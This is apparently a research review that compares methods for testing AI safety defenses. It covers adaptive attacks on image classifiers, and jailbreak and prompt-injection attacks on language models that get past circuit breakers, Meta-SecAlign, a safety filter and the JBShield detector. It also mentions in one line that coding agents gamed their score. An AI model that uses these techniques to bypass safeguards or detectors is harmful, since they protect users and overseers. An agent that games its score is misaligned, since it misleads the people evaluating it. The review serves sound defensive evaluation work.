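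One of the broken defenses replaced each pixel value with a row of on-off switches, which have no useful gradient. Its developers wrote an attack for this format that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the switches and reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

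Researchers responded by testing more defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked 13 recent defenses from three top conferences and got past all of them, even though nearly every original paper had included an adaptive attack. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault in the original attacks was an objective whose optimum did not necessarily fool the classifier, so even a perfect search could have failed.

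These counts do not give a failure rate for defenses in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 to illustrate different ideas and did not try to reduce every classifier to 0%. But their result shows that an attack described as "adaptive" in a paper may still be too weak to test the defense properly. The developers of these defenses knew they should adapt their attacks and tried to, but they still overestimated how well their defenses worked.

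### Settings mattered there too

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, list poorly chosen settings and too few steps among the reasons the best attacks of the time could fail. They compared their new attack with established ones, trying up to 96 settings for each rival to keep the comparison fair. For the attack by Carlini and Wagner, a learning rate ten times too large or too small reduced performance by almost 50%, and bigger errors made the attack useless. Using one setting for all models, as a default attack does, reduced its performance by 16%. The new attack's performance fell by less than 15% when its main setting was off by a factor of 100.

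Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to eliminate the tuning. The most popular image attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. Users normally fix the step size in advance, and a bad choice can make a weak classifier look robust. In Croce and Hein's version, the user chooses only the number of steps. The attack starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have helped, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

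The standard objective can also fail when a classifier is extremely confident, because the objective's gradient can round to zero and leave PGD with no direction to search in. A developer can cause this by multiplying the classifier's internal scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore added an objective that such scaling does not affect. They combined the two versions of their attack with two existing attacks of different kinds, one of which uses no gradients, and called the package AutoAttack.

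AutoAttack was run on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, without being adjusted for the individual defenses. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

AutoAttack is a default attack under the definitions above, built so that its default settings work well on most targets. It automates much of the tuning, but people still have to do the adapting. This is consistent with the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

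### Why default attacks are riskier for language models

Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers were an unusual case. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks, with help from software. Against image classifiers, algorithms such as PGD needed little compute and worked far better than any person could. People wrote the code, including any changes the defense called for, and the algorithm searched for the attacks. Researchers then took the same approach to language models, but the algorithms they developed were slow and needed a lot of compute, and human experts routinely did better.

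Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain some of the reasons why defenders can't simply run a program that searches for strong adaptive attacks. An image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, while text changes only in whole tokens, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks on text. It is also harder to write a formula for whether a reply is harmful than for whether a classifier has mislabeled an image. Many successful jailbreaks depend on techniques such as persuasion or role-play, which are hard to turn into a quantity that an algorithm can increase.

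Default attacks were therefore more reliable for images, though still not safe to rely on. Across 43 image classifiers, Croce and Hein found that a good standard version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 48.5% for their improved version with the new objective. The default overestimated accuracy under attack by about six percentage points on average, and by much more on some defenses. On LAT, people outperformed the pooled default attacks by 65 points, so those attacks fell short of the worst case by at least that much.

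An algorithm's failure to break a defense was also stronger evidence of robustness in image research than it is for chatbots. A person editing pixels by hand was very unlikely to fool an image classifier that PGD could not, but a person may well jailbreak a chatbot within half an hour even if GCG can't, and a public chatbot will face human attackers. Developers who follow the testing methods of image research without equally strong algorithms can end up with a very loose lower bound on a chatbot's vulnerability and no sign that anything is wrong.

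It is harder to say how much of this difference is permanent. Rando and colleagues support the claim that manual attacks outperform automated ones by citing a study by Li and colleagues that ran every algorithm at its default settings. Nasr and colleagues rely on other evidence, mainly public red-teaming competitions. The obstacles that Rando and colleagues describe are real, but algorithms may seem weak against language models partly because researchers run them untuned, as they often did with image classifiers.

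## How much do tuning and compute change an attack's success?

Li and colleagues ran every algorithm at its default settings, so part of the gap they found might disappear with tuning or more computation. To measure that part alone, a test has to keep the kind of attack and its objective the same and change only how the search runs. Two teams have come close to this. One worked on the circuit-breaker defense, which Li and colleagues tested as RR, and the other compared 33 attacks under a common budget.

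### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still produce the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to address this weakness by disrupting the production of the answer itself. Zou had also led the work on GCG.

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The training method compares these representations with those of a frozen copy of the original model. It uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep. If r is a representation in the original model and r′ the corresponding one in the model being trained, the two losses are:

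rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(r, r′))

retain loss (ordinary text) = ‖r − r′‖

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Lowering the first loss therefore pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from the original model's, and the output tends to become gibberish. The second loss penalizes any change on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. Training took 20 minutes on one A100, about as long as GCG needs for a single test case on a model of similar size.

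On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Zou and colleagues' defense reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, while the model's score on a test of chat quality went from 8.05 to 8.00. They argued that the defense should work against unforeseen attacks because it acts on the harmful answer rather than the prompt. But they used a fixed set of attacks from HarmBench's validation data to help choose its settings.

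To support their broader claim, Zou and colleagues included an attack far stronger than anything a chatbot user could attempt. A language model first converts each input token into a vector, called its embedding. GCG searches among real tokens, but the input embedding attack adjusts the vectors directly, using the same token-forcing loss. The vectors need not correspond to any token, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps, much as image attacks do. The attacker must be able to feed raw vectors into the model, which in practice requires a copy of the weights, and Zou and colleagues call this threat model unrealistically strong. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on their Mistral 7B model with circuit breakers and 9.6% of the time on the Llama 3 version.

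The embedding attack's 15.7% success rate on the Mistral model should have raised suspicion, because PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time using only text. An attacker who can enter any vectors can also enter the vectors of every prompt that PAIR wrote, so the best embedding attack can't do worse than PAIR, and 15.7% had to be an underestimate.

### Three changes to the embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious for a different reason. In other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed, so a 9.6% success rate suggested a problem with the attack. They made three changes to the published code.

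The first was the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The original attack used plain gradient descent, which moves each number in proportion to its gradient. Schwinn and Geisler found this version very sensitive to the learning rate, the factor that scales every step. They replaced it with signed gradient descent, which uses only the direction of the gradient and moves every number by the same amount:

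plain: e ← e − η · g

signed: e ← e − η · sign(g)

Here e is one number in the embedding, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. They kept η at its original value, but the step sizes can still differ greatly. If g is 0.001, the signed update moves e a thousand times as far.

Schwinn and Geisler's second change was to start the search from a short instruction in plain English. The original search started from a row of identical filler characters, and the models would produce the desired opening and then continue with more filler, which satisfied the loss but gave the attacker nothing useful. Schwinn and Geisler wrote the instruction once, after noticing this problem, and did not try to improve it.

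The third change was to check for success more often. Their version generated a response after every fifth step of the search, up to 20 responses per request, and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful.

| Version of the attack | ASR on Mistral 7B with RR | ASR on Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
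| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points on each model without using more compute. Schwinn and Geisler did not test them separately, so it is unclear which mattered more. The remaining 43 to 48 points came from generating and judging more responses. This gain is partly due to a stronger attack, since a real attacker can also take the best of 20 responses, and partly due to a more generous way of counting successes. To check the judge, they read 20 random responses and found one that it had wrongly marked as harmful, although other responses to the same request were harmful. They also read 20 responses that the judge had marked as failures and found three that were successes. This check is too small to establish that the true success rate is exactly 100%, but errors at this rate could not have produced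 the whole increase.

The original attack was badly set up, so under the definitions used here, this is closer to a better default attack than to a tuned one. The pair did not search settings systematically, and the same procedure also reached 100% on three ordinary models without circuit breakers.

The result is little evidence of what someone who can only type prompts could do, since no text corresponds to the vectors that the attack finds. Schwinn and Geisler recommend such attacks mainly as a sanity check, and consider them a realistic threat only for models whose weights anyone can download. But the result does undercut the stronger claim about circuit breakers, that the training removed the model's ability to produce harmful answers. If it had, no input of any kind should have brought them back.

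The developers' 7.9% figure for CYGNET also came from the embedding attack. Schwinn and Geisler tested only the two released models, not CYGNET, so its figure may be as misleading as the figures for those two were.

### Tuning a whole collection of attacks

*Claudini*, the 2026 paper that counted GCG's descendants, offers a much broader test than one repaired attack, which could be a special case. It collected 33 earlier methods and reduced each to the same task, finding a suffix that makes a model output a given sequence of tokens. It removed most of the parts designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusal phrases and feedback from a judge. All the methods then optimized the token-forcing loss with the same suffix length and amount of computation.

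The target sequences were ten random tokens each, and the suffixes were 15 tokens long. Random targets have no meaning, so a method can't succeed by exploiting what the model is already likely to produce. Each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By the team's formula, that is enough for roughly 500 to 600 steps of standard GCG on a model with 7 billion parameters, or about one default run.

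The team then picked 25 of the best methods and tuned each with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. After tuning, the team ran the 12 best methods on new targets and on four other models. The table gives the average loss over all five models, where lower is better.

| Method | Loss with original settings | Loss after tuning |
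|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 | 3.68 |
| SM-GCG | 5.71 | 4.24 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 | 5.18 |
| DeGCG | 5.33 | 5.37 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning improved nine of the 12 attacks. GCG, the usual default attack, ranked eighth with its original settings. After tuning, it matched TAO, a 2026 method that ranked second among the untuned attacks. Results varied a lot between targets, so small differences between methods mean little, but tuning GCG, a 2023 algorithm, appears to have helped about as much as three years of new algorithms. AutoPrompt, the other attack with access to the weights in the study by Li and colleagues, ranked 20th with a loss of 9.24.

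Tuning made three methods worse. The clearest case is ADC, which represents each position in the suffix as a mixture of many tokens and gradually narrows it to one. Tuning ADC on Qwen with Optuna lowered its loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on each of the other four models, for instance from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2 7B.

Tuned settings can also overfit to the training targets. Optuna scored each trial on a handful of these targets, and the loss on them kept falling after the loss on new targets had stopped improving. For I-GCG-LSGM on Qwen, tuning lowered the training loss by 2.08 (from 3.78 to 1.70) but the loss on new targets by only 1.57 (from 4.02 to 2.45), so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the training targets. Tuning an attack on the same behaviors used for scoring would include that quarter in the reported gain, which is a good reason for HarmBench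 to set aside separate behaviors for development.

Tuning lowered GCG's loss on Llama 3 8B, the model family behind all three open defenses in the study by Li and colleagues, from 3.55 to 2.72. Because these are losses and not success rates, they have limited bearing on the human comparison. A tuned GCG would probably have done better than 2.9% on RR and LAT, but we can't infer from the loss on random tokens whether it would have reached 5% or 50%.

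### Attack algorithms written by agents

Optuna can only adjust the numbers that an algorithm's author left adjustable. To allow broader changes, *Claudini* also gave AI coding agents the code and results of all 33 methods and a way to run experiments under the same fixed budget. An agent would read the earlier results, write a new variant of the algorithm, test it and use the outcome to plan the next one. The agents wrote programs that search for attack prompts rather than writing the prompts themselves.

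The main run used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lasted 100 experiments. By the sixth experiment, the agent had a method that beat the best result from Optuna's 2,500 trials. Version 82, which had the lowest training loss, reached a loss of 0.12 on the training targets and about 0.27 on new ones, compared with 1.41 and 2.24 for the best tuned method.

This advantage did not extend to every model. For each model, the table gives the lowest loss on new targets achieved by any untuned method, any tuned method and version 82.

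| Model | Best untuned method | Best tuned method | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |

Version 82 won by a wide margin on two models and narrowly on a third. On Llama 2 7B it did worse than GCG at its original settings, which scored 4.15. The main claim that the agents' methods outperform all existing ones is true of the average over the five models, where version 82 scores 1.85 and the best tuned method 2.51. But an evaluator working on a single model should still try the older attacks.

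The comparison between Optuna and the agent was also slightly unequal. Optuna worked only on Qwen, while the agent moved on to Llama 2 after 19 experiments and to Gemma after 63, so it had more opportunity to learn what works in general before writing its later versions. This doesn't seem to explain much, because version 15, which the agent wrote while still working on Qwen, averages 1.88 over the five models, practically the same as version 82.

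The agent also did a lot of tuning, so it is harder to say how much of its gain came from new algorithms. Most of its versions changed only the settings of an earlier version. Version 82 itself is one of 46 such variants of version 26, which merged two earlier versions. The order of the versions helps a little. Version 6 combined ADC with a trick from I-GCG that rescales the gradient as it passes back through the model, and it already beat everything Optuna had found. Optuna had tuned ADC alone and made it worse on average. Seven rounds of tuning version 6 lowered the loss to 0.54. So the first jump came from combining two methods, and a good part of the later progress came from tuning the result.

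*Claudini* found that the agents mostly recombined published ideas, and that their few new ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. The agents did much worse without the library of methods. When it started with GCG and an internet connection instead, Opus 4.6 got the training loss down only to 2.12. From the same starting point, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent most of its time adjusting GCG's settings and ended at 6.03, compared with 1.06 when it had the full library.

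### Attacks on two real defenses

The team next tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The model receives the user's request in one part of its input and untrusted data in another, and should ignore any instructions in the data. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) reports a near-zero attack success rate for injections into ordinary instruction-following tasks.

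The test used 50 harmless requests. An attack succeeded if text planted in the data made the model output a specific word instead of doing what the user asked. This criterion leaves almost no room for judging errors. The best Optuna-tuned method succeeded on 82% of the requests. The best methods written by Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each succeeded on 100%, and GPT-5.5's best legitimate method succeeded on 92%.

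None of the agents had worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection. They had developed their algorithms on random tokens and smaller models, and the team ran those algorithms against Meta-SecAlign without changes. The algorithms broke the defense every time, even though they count as default attacks under this report's definitions.

No existing method succeeded on more than 82% of requests, with or without tuning. *Claudini* does not state the best untuned success rate in its text, which leaves unclear how much of the 82% came from tuning. The increase from 82% to 100% is nine of the 50 requests, and it includes any effect of the tuning the agents gave their own methods.

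The attacker in this test had considerable advantages over someone planting text in a web page, who usually can't use the model's weights or see the user's request. The search also worked directly on tokens, and some of the resulting suffixes may become different tokens when converted to text and tokenized again. The near-zero figure from the model's developers and the 82% therefore describe different attackers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

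The second target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that filters messages by deciding whether they violate a safety policy it is given. Here the agent developed its methods on the target itself, using one harmful query for training, and the team then tested them on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a success if the filter passed the query, though a real attacker would still have to get an answer from the model behind the filter.

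| Method | Training loss | Loss on new queries | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The success rates follow the loss on new queries exactly and are almost unrelated to the training loss. Of the five attacks, TAO scored best on the single training query but worst on the other 40, so choosing an attack by its performance on the training query would have meant choosing the weakest.

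*Claudini* describes no Optuna tuning of the older methods for the filter, so ordinary tuning might have closed a good deal of the 32-point gap between I-GCG and the agent's best method. The Meta-SecAlign experiment has results for tuned methods but not for untuned ones, so neither experiment can show how much of the success rate comes from tuning and how much from new algorithms. Only the random-target experiment includes untuned methods, tuned methods and the agent's methods. The average loss there falls from 3.23 for the best untuned method to 2.51 for the best tuned one and 1.85 for the agent's best, two drops of about the same size.

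The experiments on the filter also give limited evidence of how compute affects an attack's success. While the agent was developing its methods, each attack could use only 10¹⁵ operations. At that budget, an early version built on MAC had a loss of 4.19 on the training query, and the agent's method from the first run had a loss of 1.20. In the final comparison, with a budget 300 times as large, MAC's loss was 0.03 and that of the agent's method was 0.30, so MAC had moved from far behind to ahead. This is a single query and the two versions of MAC may differ in their settings, but it suggests that a ranking of attacks at one budget may not hold at another. A defense tested only with a small budget could look strong just because the search had not finished.

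### Should agent-written attacks be a minimum requirement?

*Claudini* argues that anyone proposing a new defense should be expected to test it against attacks developed by AI agents, and that a defense that can't withstand them has no credible claim to robustness. It also argues that anyone proposing a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older attacks, since beating an untuned older attack may show only that nobody had tuned it.

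The best argument for the proposal is that labs that can afford to train a defense can usually afford to tune the attacks too, so expense is no longer much of an excuse for running default attacks. The agents in these experiments ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, with five A100 chips per run. They needed little human supervision, although some of them gamed their score and the team had to step in.

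But the requirement would expose only some weak defenses. All of these attacks need the model's weights and search for a string of tokens that forces a chosen output. LAT resisted GCG but failed against people chatting with the model, who used ordinary conversation that no suffix search would produce. A defense could resist every algorithm in the *Claudini* library and still fail against people in this way.

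## How much does the attack's objective matter?

Tuning and extra computation help an attack reach a lower loss, but a low loss is useful to the attacker only if the model also gives a harmful answer. The token-forcing loss is a proxy for that answer and rewards only an agreeable opening. The proxy can fail because the model may produce the opening and then refuse or write nonsense. It can also fail when a defense suppresses that opening but the model would still give the harmful answer after a different one.

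### Agreeing without helping

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, that succeeded by its own measure, but the model still completed its reply harmlessly. GCG had found a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely (a loss of about 0.5).

For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labeled every reply by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and tended to begin as the attacker wanted, then stop short or give a useless and sometimes sarcastic answer.

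Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals but more of these useless answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. The team then bypassed the search by writing the opening into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and letting the model continue. This method succeeded only slightly more often than GCG. A real suffix can also influence what comes after the opening, so the test isn't a perfect substitute for an attack, but it suggests that even a flawless search for this opening would have failed on most requests.

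*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) offers a partial explanation. Its searches often found prompts that made the model repeat the opening's wording, which lowers the loss without making the model more likely to help. Llama 2 was especially likely to go back to refusing after such an opening.

A lenient judge can hide the problem. On Gemma 2, hand labels gave a success rate of about 10%, but automated judges gave rates of up to nearly 40% because they counted many of the incomplete and useless answers as successes.

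### Choosing a better opening

The usual opening also doesn't suit every model. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that the probability of Llama 3 8B beginning its reply with "Here" was 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "Sure". The loss on that first word is 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure", so an attack that targets "Sure" starts much further from its goal.

Zhu and colleagues automated the choice of opening. They collected candidates from models without safety training and scored each on how often the target went on to give a complete harmful answer after it and how likely the target already was to produce it. These scores often conflict, since a longer opening commits the model to more but is less likely to appear. The researchers did not change GCG. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent with one opening per request.

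| Model | Usual opening, 20-token suffix | Usual opening, 40-token suffix | Selected opening, 20-token suffix | Selected opening, 40-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 9.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

Longer suffixes generally lowered the loss with either kind of opening. On the three newer models, they hardly helped when GCG targeted the usual opening, but they added 8 to 15 points with the selected ones. On Llama 2, they added about 13 points even with the usual opening. That makes sense, because attacks on Llama 2 mostly failed when it refused outright, so getting it to agree at all was still the main obstacle.

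The team used its own judge both to select the openings and to score the attacks, which could have inflated the results, but scores from three other judges also improved. According to the team, none of the models gave materially harmful information that isn't available on the internet. These success rates therefore measure how often the safety training failed, but give little indication of how much danger resulted.

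### Other openings against circuit breakers

Thompson and Sklar's group, Confirm Labs, tried the same idea on circuit breakers within days of the code's release. Their post *breaking circuit breakers* (2024) calls the defense moderately vulnerable to a change of opening. They based this on a single request, for which the fourth opening they tried worked.

One commenter objected that the team had in effect tuned the attack on one example and then tested it on the same example. He also thought that developers could easily train against such openings, and that forcing attackers to make four times as many runs would be a strong result for circuit breakers. The team answered that finding a working opening had been very easy, and that no model they had seen came close to resisting the whole range of possible openings. Both sides have a point, because one example is enough to prove that the defense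 can be bypassed but doesn't show how many requests the attack works on.

The post reports that circuit breakers are much more vulnerable to an objective that relies less on the opening. The team fine-tuned a copy of a model to comply with harmful requests, then searched for a prompt that made the original model's internal representations resemble the copy's. The attacker still changes only the target's prompt. According to the post, this attack broke the defense easily, even when the prompt also had to read like fluent text.

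The team also found that the defended model refused 38.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 4% without the defense. On 200 ordinary user prompts, refusals rose only from 5.5% to 9%. Some of the defense's apparent robustness may therefore come from the model refusing more often when a prompt contains certain words.

### Using the judge's score as the objective

Geisler and colleagues dropped the requirement of a particular opening. Their objective is the average score that a judge would give to the model's own replies:

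J(x) = E[R(y)], with y drawn from P(y | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model replies with y. R(y) is the judge's score for that reply, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. E is the average over all possible replies, weighted by their probability. If the judge is well calibrated, meaning that replies scored 0.8 are harmful 80% of the time, then J(x) is the probability of getting a harmful reply.

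GCG needs a gradient of this quantity to shortlist its token changes, but nobody can list every possible reply. The team used REINFORCE, a 1992 method from reinforcement learning. (Other attackers use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts, but here it only guides the search for a suffix.) The method rests on a short piece of algebra. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input:

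∇J(x) = Σ R(y) · ∇P(y | x)

= Σ P(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log P(y | x)

= E[R(y) · ∇log P(y | x)]

The sums run over all replies. The second line follows because ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P = P · ∇log P. R(y) needs no gradient because the judge receives the original request and the reply but not the suffix. The last line is an average over replies, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling a few replies, scoring them and computing ∇log P for each. GCG already computes ∇log P for its fixed opening.

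An estimate from a few replies is noisy, so the team compares each reply with the others. For K replies y₁ to y_K:

∇J(x) ≈ (1/K) · Σ [R(yᵢ) − bᵢ] · ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average score of the other K − 1 replies. Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search tries to make the harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely. If all the replies scored the same, every weight would be zero, and the team adds a small correction to keep the search moving in that case.

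The standard objective is a special case of this formula. If the only "reply" is the fixed opening, with a score of 1 and nothing to compare it with, the formula reduces to ∇log P of that opening, regardless of what the model would actually say.

The attack uses up to four replies per step: the model's likeliest reply, a random reply, the most likely harmful reply found so far, and a seed, normally the usual opening. Two of these are not fresh samples from the model, so the estimate is biased. The team accepts this bias for speed. On undefended Llama 3 8B, adding just the random reply to the usual opening left the success rate at about 35%. Including harmful replies found along the way raised it to 56%, and including the likeliest reply raised it to 73%.

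### What the 50% on circuit breakers includes

According to the paper's abstract, the attack success rate on circuit breakers rises from 2% to 50%, but the attack that reached 50% differs from the standard one in other ways besides its objective. The success rates below are for the GCG version of the attack, on HarmBench's plain requests.

| Objective | Opening or seed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
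|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual opening | 35% | 2% |
| Standard | Selected with *AdvPrefix* | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | Usual opening | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | Selected with *AdvPrefix* | 81% | 48% |
| REINFORCE | Harmful reply from undefended Llama 3 | no figure | 50%, on a subset |

To get the 50%, Geisler and colleagues first attacked the undefended model and used its most harmful replies as seeds against the defended model. They counted only the behaviors on which the first attack had succeeded. This changed the list of behaviors as well as the seeds, and it excluded behaviors that were hard to elicit even without circuit breakers. If the subset is the 73% of behaviors on which REINFORCE broke the undefended model, half of it is about 37% of the full list, plus any successes the attack might have had on the rest. The 48% in the row above is not restricted in this way and is the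 better number to quote.

The table also helps with the dispute over the Confirm Labs post. Better openings alone raised the success rate on circuit breakers from 2% to 14%. The weakness was real but less general than the single example suggested, at least for openings chosen this way. The team had selected them for the undefended model, and openings selected for the defended one might work better.

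A REINFORCE step takes on average 9.4 times as much computation as a standard GCG step. To check whether this explained the gain, the team gave standard GCG 5,000 steps instead of 500. On undefended Llama 3, REINFORCE still did better at most running times. They did not make this comparison on circuit breakers, though extra steps would have to raise standard GCG's success rate there far above 2% to close the gap.

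A more serious worry is that the same HarmBench judge both guided the GCG attack and scored its results. A search guided by a judge may find replies that the judge wrongly accepts. The team also applied REINFORCE to a text version of PGD, using one judge for guidance and another for scoring. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with replies cut off at 128 tokens, the success rate was 96% under the guiding judge and 70% under the scoring judge. With the standard objective, the rates were 66% and 58%. The gap between the judges grew from 8 points to 26, so part of the improvement was specific to the guiding judge, although the rate under the scoring judge also rose by 12 points.

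The GCG results on circuit breakers lack that check. The team saw no systematic judging problems in a random sample of replies, but reports that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the 48% may be answers of little use.

Geisler and colleagues call their objective adaptive because it follows the target's replies. But nobody changed it to counter circuit breakers, so under the definitions above the 23% came from a default attack with a better objective.

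### An objective that includes the detector

Against a detector, an attacker must get a harmful answer without being caught, but the standard objective does not account for the detector. JBShield, for example, uses the model's internal representation of a prompt to compute a toxic score, which reflects how much the prompt resembles harmful requests, and a jailbreak score, which reflects how much it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It can also adjust the model's representations to steer it toward a safe answer.

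JBShield's developers tested an adaptive attack, a version of GCG with an objective modified to change the two scores, and reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the original paper doesn't describe this objective in detail and that they could find no public code for it. Other researchers therefore couldn't judge how strong the attack was. Standard GCG also failed to evade JBShield in Derya and Sunar's experiments.

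They then tried several objectives within the same search, with full access to the model and the detector and up to 600 steps per prompt. One objective weakened an internal signal that earlier research had linked to refusal. Others lowered the detector's scores, and the final objective did both.

Derya and Sunar calculate success rates as a share of the suffixes that the search produced, leaving out prompts for which it produced none. The last column converts their figures into successes per 100 prompts.

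| What the objective lowered | Suffixes from 100 prompts | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Both detector scores, equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal signal and toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The paper concludes that an attack on JBShield has to suppress refusal as well as evade the detector. Its results don't support this for the detector alone, where lowering only the toxic score worked on as many prompts. The combined objective looks better there only because more of its searches were abandoned. It may be more useful against the full defense with the steering step, where it reached 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 prompts, but Derya and Sunar give no figure for lowering only the toxic score in that setting.

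Across five settings, the combined objective averaged a 46.2% success rate against the detector by their count, or about 43% when all prompts are counted. It also kept working when they recalibrated JBShield with more or fewer examples. These results come from only one model, but they refute a claim of 0% success on that model.

JBShield lets a prompt through if either of its two scores is low enough, so an attack needs to lower only one. Trying to lower both reached only 14%, compared with 53.4%, because changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. This is another adaptive attack that missed most of a defense's weakness.

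The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement. It compares the refusal signal at three layers and five token positions with the patterns of ordinary prompts, and their best adaptive attack got past it only 7% of the time. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict because weakening the refusal signal makes the pattern look less like a harmless prompt's. That is plausible, but they tried only two adaptive objectives, and JBShield's history is a good reason to wait until someone else has tried to break the new defense.

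### How large is the effect?

Changing the objective can turn an attack that almost never works into one that works about half the time, but the size of the gain depends on the model and the rest of the attack. On Llama 3.1, the openings selected by Zhu and colleagues added 37 points when GCG was limited to a 40-token suffix. When GCG could write the whole prompt, it succeeded 47.0% of the time with the usual opening and 58.9% with the selected one, a gain of only 12 points. On Llama 3, letting GCG write the whole prompt raised the gain from 53 points to 65.

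These figures are probably too high. People who invent an objective choose which experiments to run, and they are more likely to publish when it works. The experiments also mostly kept GCG's other settings at or near their defaults, so a well-tuned search with the standard objective might have narrowed some of the gaps. Tuning could not have closed all of them on the newer models, where even writing the opening into the reply by hand usually failed.

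For circuit breakers, the effect is large enough to matter when comparing automated attacks with human ones. Li and colleagues measured success rates of 51.7% for human red-teamers and 2.9% for standard GCG on this defense. In another study, GCG with a better objective and better openings reached 48%. The two studies used different behaviors, and Li and colleagues checked the human successes much more strictly, so the 48% result does not prove that GCG can match people. But it does make standard GCG's 2.9% very weak evidence that algorithms can't do what the red-teamers did.

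A bad proxy can't explain every low score in that study, though. PAIR optimizes for a judge's score instead of a fixed opening, and its success rate was still below 6% against both circuit breakers and LAT.

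## What happened when attacks were adapted to published defenses?

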